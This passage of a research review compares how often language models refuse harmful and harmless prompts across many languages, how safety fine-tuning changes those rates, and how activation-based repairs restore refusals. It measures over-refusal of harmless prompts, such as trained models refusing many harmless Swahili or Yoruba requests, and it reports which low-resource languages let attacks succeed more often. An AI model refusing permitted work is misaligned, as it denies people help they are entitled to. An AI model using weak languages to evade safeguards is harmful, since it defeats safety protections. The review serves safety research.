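where R is the score of the model's answer, π is the probability that the model gives this answer and π₀ is the probability that the supervised model gave it. The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The table gives the share of relevant answers that were harmful, with the reduction from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Model | High-resource (%) | Reduction | Low-resource (%) | Reduction |
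|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4 | – | 80.4 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 20.0 | 70.6 | 9.8 |
| Preference training after fine-tuning | 66.0 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 41.8 | 57.0 | 23.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped the high-resource languages twice as much as the low-resource ones, and preference training then undid part of the gain in both groups. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model in one low-resource language at a time, but it improved in neither group. Every language had received the same examples, and the groups had been only 3 points apart before training. They therefore argued that the bottleneck was pretraining, in which the model had seen too little text in the low-resource languages to benefit from safety examples in them.

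That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of weak pretraining from those of bad translation. The translation software was probably less accurate in Kamba or Igbo than in Spanish, so the low-resource examples may have been worse. The percentages also leave out irrelevant answers, which made up two-thirds to three-quarters of the untrained model's output. With those included, refusals rose after supervised fine-tuning from roughly 7% to 16% of all answers in the high-resource group and from 5% to 8% in the low-resource group.

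The training results are mostly group averages, so they do not show whether languages within a group became more alike. Shen and colleagues also did not test harmless prompts.

### English-only and multilingual training

Krasnodębska and colleagues changed the training languages while keeping the method the same. RefusEU includes 2,889 training examples in each of twelve European languages, and each example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these examples to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

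The team again started from Llama 3.1 models that had lost most of their ability to refuse. Attacks succeeded 59% of the time on the 8B model and 68% on the 70B model. The team trained four copies of each model: one on all twelve languages (34,668 examples), one on six high-resource languages (17,334), one on English alone (2,889) and one on every language except English (31,779). Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in per cent for the 8B model, then for the 70B model. "Original" is Meta's release.

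| Language | Original | All twelve | High-resource only | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| German | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 4.4 / 1.7 | 1.7 / 1.4 | 2.1 / 0.1 |
| Italian | 2.9 / 2.3 | 2.4 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 1.1 | 2.9 / 3.7 | 1.2 / 2.1 |
| French | 1.6 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 5.0 / 0.2 | 4.3 / 0.4 | 1.9 / 0.6 |
| Spanish | 2.9 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
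| Portuguese | 3.6 / 1.8 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 1.5 |
| Polish | 2.3 / 3.3 | 5.8 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 2.1 | 2.0 / 8.3 |
| Czech | 13.0 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 0.5 | 2.1 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 0.6 |
| Slovak | 12.2 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 0.7 | 5.0 / 5.8 | 3.6 / 13.5 | 3.6 / 0.4 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 / 7.4 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 3.1 / 11.1 | 2.1 / 19.8 | 1.1 / 4.2 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 / 4.9 | 6.9 / 0.3 | 5.7 / 5.9 | 3.4 / 8.2 | 3.6 / 1.9 |
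| Latvian | 34.6 / 5.6 | 8.9 / 1.1 | 5.4 / 6.7 | 6.2 / 7.5 | 5.3 / 1.8 |
| *Average* | 10.3 / 3.0 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 5.1 | 2.1 / 2.0 |

The choice of safety training languages clearly affected how often attacks on the 70B model succeeded. Slovenian and Lithuanian have nearly equal shares of the web, but after English-only training, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 8.2% in Lithuanian. Training on all twelve languages lowered the rates to 1.5% and 0.3%. The gap narrowed partly because both rates were close to zero, and attacks still succeeded more often in Slovenian, by a factor of about five.

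For the 8B model, English-only training lowered the average attack success rate more than training on all twelve languages did, and the copy trained without English had the lowest average. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest attack success for both sizes, but their figures show this only for the 70B model. The original 8B model had an 18-point gap between Slovenian and Lithuanian, and every type of training reduced that gap to about 5 points or less.

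In seven of the eleven other languages, the English-only copy of the 8B model had a lower attack success rate than a copy trained on the same number of examples in the language itself. In Portuguese, for example, the rate was 0.4% for the English-only copy and 4.9% for the copy trained in Portuguese.

The language of the answers may explain why the 8B and 70B models differ. After English-only training, the 8B model's share of answers in the prompt's language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always answered in the prompt's language. Perhaps the 8B model learned to refuse in English whatever the prompt's language, while the 70B model had to refuse in Slovenian and often failed to.

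In the 70B experiment, the copy trained on all twelve languages saw twelve times as many examples as the English-only copy, so the amount of training could account for some of its advantage. Both models had also been through Meta's safety training before others removed their refusals, so the new examples may have mostly restored behaviour the models had already learned.

Answer quality declined only slightly. Training on all twelve languages changed Global-MMLU scores by less than one point in every language tested. A judge model also rated answers to 50 everyday writing prompts per language. In the 8B model, fluency and correctness fell more in the lower-resource languages than in the others. In the 70B model, fluency mostly improved but correctness usually fell, again most in the lower-resource languages.

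The preferred answer in every RefusEU example was a refusal, which could teach a model to refuse harmless requests too, but Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure this. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports a test of a public Llama model trained on RefusEU, using the 315 prompts of Deng and colleagues. Attack success was zero in English and almost zero in nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which RefusEU covers. The safety training may have transferred well between languages, or the model may simply refuse nearly everything, and testing it on harmless prompts would show which explanation is right.

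### Gaps within a tier after training

*How I Aligned Your Model* measures both kinds of refusal in many more languages. For its dataset, MSafeTemp (October 2026), language models turned each English safety prompt into harmful and harmless versions in other languages. The harmless versions closely resemble the harmful ones, so they are the type of borderline example that Ning and colleagues suspected Claude's training lacked in Arabic and Thai.

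The training data cover 44 languages, with about the same number of templates in each. The test covers 60 languages and is built from a separate set of 200 English prompts. The team fine-tuned several open models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to the models' own answers. The table gives average rates for the versions already trained as assistants.

| Model | Measure | Before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) |
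|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Attack success | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Apertus-8B | Harmless refusal | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless refusal | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Attack success | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Harmless refusal | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

The gains came at some cost in ability. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

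Sorting the per-language results by the tiers of Aziz and colleagues shows whether languages within a tier became more alike. The two studies share nine high-tier languages besides English, six medium-tier ones and three low-tier ones (Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba). MSafeTemp's training data include all 18. The next table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest rate in each tier, before training and after DPO.

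| Measure | Tier | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | High | 6.6 → 1.0 | 14.0 → 1.2 | 24.5 → 1.9 |
| Attack success | Medium | 10.0 → 0.9 | 20.4 → 0.5 | 13.6 → 6.2 |
| Attack success | Low | 17.9 → 0.2 | 5.1 → 1.2 | 14.5 → 22.1 |
| Harmless refusal | High | 14.3 → 4.8 | 9.2 → 3.3 | 10.1 → 16.5 |
| Harmless refusal | Medium | 11.7 → 7.3 | 7.0 → 3.1 | 2.2 → 25.5 |
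| Harmless refusal | Low | 7.1 → 23.0 | 5.8 → 10.2 | 0.3 → 45.1 |

Gaps in attack success nearly vanished in Apertus and Llama. They also shrank in Olmo's high and medium tiers, but its attack success in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's Amharic answers may at first have been too poor to help an attacker, and training on Amharic could have made them more coherent without making the model refuse.

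In the low tier, gaps between languages in the refusal of harmless prompts widened in all three models. Tagalog and Swahili have almost the same crawl share, and before training Olmo refused at most about 1% of harmless prompts in either language. After training, it refused 21.9% in Tagalog and 45.1% in Swahili. The two languages had about the same number of training templates, so similar coverage evidently does not guarantee similar refusal rates.

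These refusal rates for harmless prompts are less certain than the attack success rates. Some are based on fewer than 30 answers, and human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

Safety training with MSafeTemp mostly carried over to languages that had no training data of their own. Llama's average attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the sixteen test languages without such data, and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the languages it was trained on. However, results for four African languages suggest that a language's own data still help when a model has seen little text in that language.

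| Language | In the training data | Apertus-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Olmo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 15.7 → 2.6 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 19.4 → 6.0 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 16.7 → 3.2 |

MADLAD-400 contains far more text in Hausa than in Yoruba, and before safety training, attacks on Apertus and Llama succeeded less than half as often in Hausa. After training, attacks on all three models succeeded less often in Yoruba than in Hausa. This is the best evidence that safety data can change which of two low-resource languages is more vulnerable to attacks. However, part of the improvement in Yoruba may come from the models refusing more prompts of any kind, because refusals of harmless Yoruba prompts rose from zero to 27.3% in Apertus and 14.7% in Llama.

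The large drops in Swahili and Yoruba also show that safety training can work in low-resource languages, at least in models newer than Llama 2, which limits how far Shen and colleagues' conclusion applies. Their explanation could still be partly right, since the newer models probably learned more of these languages in pretraining.

Azime and colleagues tried something similar with AfriGuard, which has 948 to 980 harmful and harmless training prompts in each of ten African languages. They trained two small models, Tiny Aya Earth and a version of Qwen3.5 adapted for African languages. One method taught a model only to give the right answer, and the second taught it to classify the risk first. Both methods shifted Tiny Aya's answers from muddled replies towards proper refusals or redirecting the user. Its score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones (F1) rose from 75.5% to about 87% on average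 in the African languages. The adapted Qwen model's answers became safer and clearer with the first method but got worse with the second, even in English. However, the second method made it better at identifying the type of risk, while the first made it worse at this.

These AfriGuard results are averages over all ten languages, so they do not show whether, for example, Hausa and Amharic moved closer together. The results on the models' behaviour also combine harmful and harmless prompts, so the effect on refusals of harmless prompts is unclear.

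### Llama 3.1's supported languages

Companies rarely say which languages their safety data cover, but lists of supported languages offer a rough clue. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists eight: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. If supported languages received more safety training, Llama 3.1 should refuse harmful requests more reliably in these languages than in others.

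Models do not consistently refuse more harmful prompts in the languages their developers list as supported. In the 23-language study by Aziz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 67.0% of harmful prompts in Hindi and 71.3% in Thai, which Meta lists as supported. It refused 86.9% in Russian and 80.6% in Polish, which Meta does not list. It refused less than 2% of harmless prompts in all four languages.

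Russian and Polish have much more web text than Hindi and Thai, so a comparison within the medium tier is fairer. Hindi and Thai have an average refusal rate of 69.2%, while the five unsupported languages (Arabic, Korean, Greek, Hebrew and Persian) average 70.0%, or 74.9% without Korean, so support brings no visible advantage in that tier. Hindi may be difficult for reasons unrelated to Meta, since Qwen2.5-7B did no better in Hindi. That explanation fits Thai less well, because Qwen's refusal rate in Thai was 81.5%.

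The MSafeTemp results for the same Llama model, before any extra training, only partly agree. Attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time in Hindi and 20.2% in Thai, the two supported languages. Polish no longer has a clear advantage over them, at 19.5%, but attacks succeeded less often in Russian (9.2%), Arabic (10.3%), Greek (14.2%) and Persian (16.3%).

The judge may have missed some polite refusals in Japanese and Korean, but this is unlikely to fully explain Llama's low refusal rates in those languages. MSafeTemp's judge checked for harmful content and found it in 21.2% of Llama's answers in Japanese and 30.7% in Korean, compared with 7.2% in French.

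Official support is thus a poor guide to refusal rates, but the comparison does not show how much safety data Llama had in any language. Meta may have used many Hindi examples with little benefit, or it may have used very few. It may also have trained on Russian without listing it as supported, and Polish could have benefited from training in other European languages. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 2, because Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered. A count of Llama 3.1's safety examples by language would allow a proper test of whether the amount of safety data explains the differences in refusal.

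## Harm that a model detects but does not refuse

Meta has not published such a count, but researchers can examine an open model's internal activations for signs of what its training lacked. If the model understands a language poorly, harmful and harmless prompts in that language should produce similar activations. If it understands the language but was trained on too little safety data in that language, the activations should differ, but the signal of harm should be too weak to trigger a refusal. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found both patterns, sometimes in the same language.

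### The harmfulness direction

When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584 numbers per token. Researchers record these numbers at one layer, for one token near the end of the prompt, across many harmful and harmless prompts. They then average each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

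The result, v, is the harmfulness direction. A prompt's harmfulness score measures how far its activations, h, lie along that direction:

s = (h · v) / |v|

The dot means to multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the products, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then v is (4, 3) and its length is 5. The average harmful prompt scores 5.2 and the average harmless one 0.2. A new prompt with activations (3, 1) scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 3, just above the halfway point of 2.7.

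The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so a model can separate prompts well and still refuse few harmful ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 4 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and the model refuses anything above the midpoint between the two averages. It will refuse about 98% of harmful prompts. If every score is 3 standard deviations lower in another language but the refusal threshold is the same, the AUC is still 0.998, but the model refuses only 16% of harmful prompts.

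Results also depend on which token's activations researchers use. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the tokens the chat format adds afterwards cluster by whether the model refuses. The same subtraction at those later tokens gives something closer to a refusal direction.

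### Poor separation or lower scores

Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions calculated from different languages were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations reduced its compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well. Since the languages seemed to share a refusal mechanism, they attributed refusal failures outside English to models poorly separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

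Their figures only partly support this. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when harmful and harmless prompts form tight clusters that are far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. By this measure, Llama separated Yoruba prompts better than German ones, yet it refused 17% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 96% in German. Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher score in Yoruba than in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher Yoruba scores to the harmful prompts forming a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless prompts.

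Ivanova's results for the larger Qwen2.5-14B fit the theory better. Silhouette scores fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. Refusal rates fell in the same order, except that Tajik and Bashkir were swapped.

Aziz and colleagues disagree with the separation theory. They calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in low-resource ones. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC mostly above 0.85. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, and fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models represent harm in these languages, but that this representation fails to trigger a refusal.

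A uniform drop in scores would not explain all of their results, because it should also reduce refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen refused far more harmless prompts in the low tier than in the high one. If some of these refusals were statements that the model did not understand the prompt, they would again suggest poor comprehension.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The harmless prompts in these tests were ordinary instructions that also differed from the harmful ones in topic and style, so a classifier could separate the two without detecting harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) showed that prompt length alone separated similar sets with an AUC of 0.69. They then trained a classifier on Qwen's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. They did this once with ordinary harmless prompts and once with prompts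 from XSTest, an English test whose harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. The table shows some of their results alongside the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured for the same model.

| Language | AUC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUC, look-alike prompts | Harmful refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 89.5 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 85.1 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 85.7 |
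| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 81.3 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 82.5 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 66.3 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 22.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 4.4 |

With ordinary prompts, the results agree with those of Aziz and colleagues. Amharic is the extreme case of high separation and low refusal, with an AUC of 0.977 and a refusal rate of 4.4%. With look-alike prompts, the Amharic AUC is barely better than guessing. The languages are also in almost the same order in the second column as they are by refusal rate (a rank correlation of 0.95). The match includes two pairs within the same tier, with Arabic above Hindi and Swahili above Amharic. The comprehension theory predicts this pattern, but the sample has only eight languages and much of the correlation comes from differences between tiers.

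The look-alike test also has weaknesses. Balani and Panda changed the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, so the drop in AUC does not come only from harder harmless prompts. Their small translation model could also make a look-alike prompt sound harmful by choosing the wrong sense of a word such as "kill". Overall translation quality does not seem to explain the pattern, because Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal back-translation scores, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Tokenisation does not fully explain it either. By their measure, Qwen's tokeniser splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, but the drop in Hindi was only a sixth as large.

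Ifebi and colleagues also used closely matched prompts, replacing only the harmful phrase in each request, but trained a separate classifier in each language. In Llama, Qwen and Aya-Expanse, the classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 in the third tier, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached 0.5, the level of chance, in the later layers. They concluded that models detect harm in the third tier, but too weakly to trigger a refusal, and often fail to detect it in the lowest tier.

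In all three models, Swahili's harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct clusters than those of the other three languages in their third tier, and they barely differed along the main refusal direction that the languages share. Classifiers trained on Swahili still worked, so much of the information about harm in Swahili prompts may lie outside the direction used for English. That would also explain why Balani and Panda's English classifier did poorly on Swahili. As with its attack success rate, Swahili is an outlier partly because it was placed in that tier.

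### The English direction in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated a direction for each language from its own harmful and harmless prompts, then compared it with the English one:

retained share = 100 × (v(language) · v(English)) / (v(English) · v(English))

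The table gives the percentage retained for translated prompts. A value of 100% means the translated harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as the English ones are. A negative value means the harmful prompts score lower than the harmless ones.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
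| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Every value is below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. In the 23-language study, Llama also refused harmful prompts more often in Swahili than in Amharic. But so did Qwen, even though it retained about the same share in both languages, so the retained share is an unreliable guide to refusal. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture hardly changed their direction, so a lack of cultural knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the weak connection.

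These figures seem to contradict the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found, but the two studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues also took the figures in the table from layer 16, about halfway through these models. Balani and Panda's English classifier for look-alike prompts worked best at layer 23 of Qwen's 28. In Ivanova's larger Qwen model, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30 but aligned with it better at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction aligned best at layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also found, in three models and eight languages, that signals of harm appear mostly in late layers. A measurement at one middle layer could therefore miss much of what a model detects.

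Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that heavy splitting by the tokeniser probably distorts the Amharic results.

### Repairing refusal with a few examples

Changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its refusals is a more direct test. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the ten high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one. They then set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They strengthened the harm signal to the level normal in high-resource languages when the classifier judged a prompt harmful, and made a refusal less likely when it judged a prompt harmless. The method did not require retraining the model.

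Each table cell gives selectivity in percentage points for the unmodified model, the repair with only high-resource data, and the repair with the target-language examples, in that order.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 13.9 → 46.0 → 46.2 | 85.2 → 91.7 → 93.1 | 37.8 → 28.0 → 52.3 |
| Amharic | −1.0 → 17.1 → 21.8 | 58.3 → 71.7 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 2.9 → 23.9 |
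| Burmese | 21.1 → 38.2 → 40.2 | 51.1 → 77.2 → 79.3 | 32.2 → 25.8 → 39.5 |
| Khmer | 24.1 → 47.0 → 58.7 | 68.9 → 79.8 → 82.7 | 39.6 → 21.7 → 53.4 |
| Sinhala | 29.8 → 44.4 → 49.1 | 61.2 → 76.6 → 82.2 | 36.1 → 26.7 → 56.2 |
| Yoruba | 3.7 → 39.2 → 38.6 | 36.2 → 56.6 → 64.8 | 11.0 → 9.1 → 23.5 |
| *Average* | 15.3 → 38.6 → 42.4 | 60.1 → 75.6 → 79.6 | 26.6 → 19.0 → 41.5 |

The new method raised average selectivity across the three models from 34.0 to 54.5 points. It increased refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Of two earlier steering methods tested with the same data, CAST left selectivity roughly unchanged at 33.6 points and AdaSteer lowered it to 6.8, mainly by causing the models to refuse about half of all harmless prompts.

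With only high-resource data, the repair lowered Llama's selectivity in every language except Amharic. Adding target-language examples then more than doubled its average selectivity. A threshold suited to high-resource languages was evidently wrong for Llama's low-resource ones, as the theory of shifted scores predicts. In Qwen and Gemma, the high-resource threshold already worked fairly well, and target-language examples added only about 4 points. Their main problem seems to have been failing to act on harm that the classifier could detect at its usual threshold.

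Some failures to refuse remained even when the classifier had detected the harm. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but the model still did not refuse most of the flagged prompts. Some of the resulting answers may have been garbled rather than harmful. In Burmese, by contrast, 89% of Qwen's remaining failures were on prompts that the classifier had missed.

Setting a threshold for each language raised selectivity in all six languages but left most of the differences between them in two of the three models, which suggests that lower scores are not the only reason for differences within the tier. The gap in selectivity between the best and worst low-tier languages shrank from 49 points to 28 in Gemma but only from 37 to 33 in Llama, and it grew from 31 to 37 in Qwen.

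The classifier also detected harm in prompts that native speakers had written or edited. Aziz and colleagues tested it on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The classifier missed about 5% of the prompts, but the unmodified models refused only 6% to 16%. With the repair, the models refused 60% to 89%. Strengthening the signal for every prompt raised refusals slightly more, to 62% to 93%, so this test shows little about whether the classifier can tell harmful local prompts from harmless ones.

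Other repairs also suggest that languages share much of the refusal mechanism. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* used the English refusal direction to restore refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method worked with little loss of helpfulness in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but overcorrected in Llama-3-8B. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found a small set of connections that several languages share, and retraining only those connections improved safety outside the high-resource languages.

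### Which languages fit which explanation

Missing safety data, like poor comprehension, could cause a model to separate harmful from harmless prompts weakly, because safety training may itself teach that separation. If a model separates the prompts well but refuses few of the harmful ones, however, that is fairly strong evidence against poor comprehension.

Belarusian is the clearest case of a harm signal that is present but too weak to trigger refusal. Qwen2.5-14B separated harmful from harmless Belarusian prompts moderately well, and adding the English refusal direction cut its compliance with harmful ones from 24% to 1%. The same explanation fits Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala in Gemma, where adding the direction raised selectivity to about 80 points in each language. Gemma evidently separated most harmful prompts in these languages from ordinary harmless ones, which suggests that it refused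 too rarely because it lacked safety data in those languages.

The results for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik fit poor comprehension better. Classifiers did badly on closely matched prompts in Yoruba, and Qwen refused 49% of harmless Yoruba prompts even after the repair. In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated, and the model still complied with more than 40% of harmful requests after the English direction was added. Amharic fits the same pattern in Qwen and Llama, where the repair raised selectivity to only 20–25 points, but not in Gemma, where selectivity reached 75 points.

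Qwen probably had too little Swahili in both pretraining and safety training. The classifier separated harmful Swahili prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and the repair more than tripled selectivity without any Swahili examples. But separation was much weaker on look-alike prompts, and selectivity after the repair was still only half of Gemma's.

Llama's low refusal rates in Japanese and Korean could reflect a pure shift in scores, because the model also refused almost no harmless prompts in either language. It is still unclear how large the failure is, though, because the measured rates depend on the classifier. When Aziz and colleagues relabelled the answers with PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, refusal rates on harmful prompts rose from 57% to 95% in Japanese and from 51% to 96% in Korean. Relabelling with Qwen3Guard raised them by only 7 or 8 points.

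Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, and it is correlational apart from the repairs. The tests require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot run them on closed models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku refused far more harmful prompts in Amharic than in Hausa. It may fail to recognise many harmful requests in Hausa, or it may recognise them and answer anyway.
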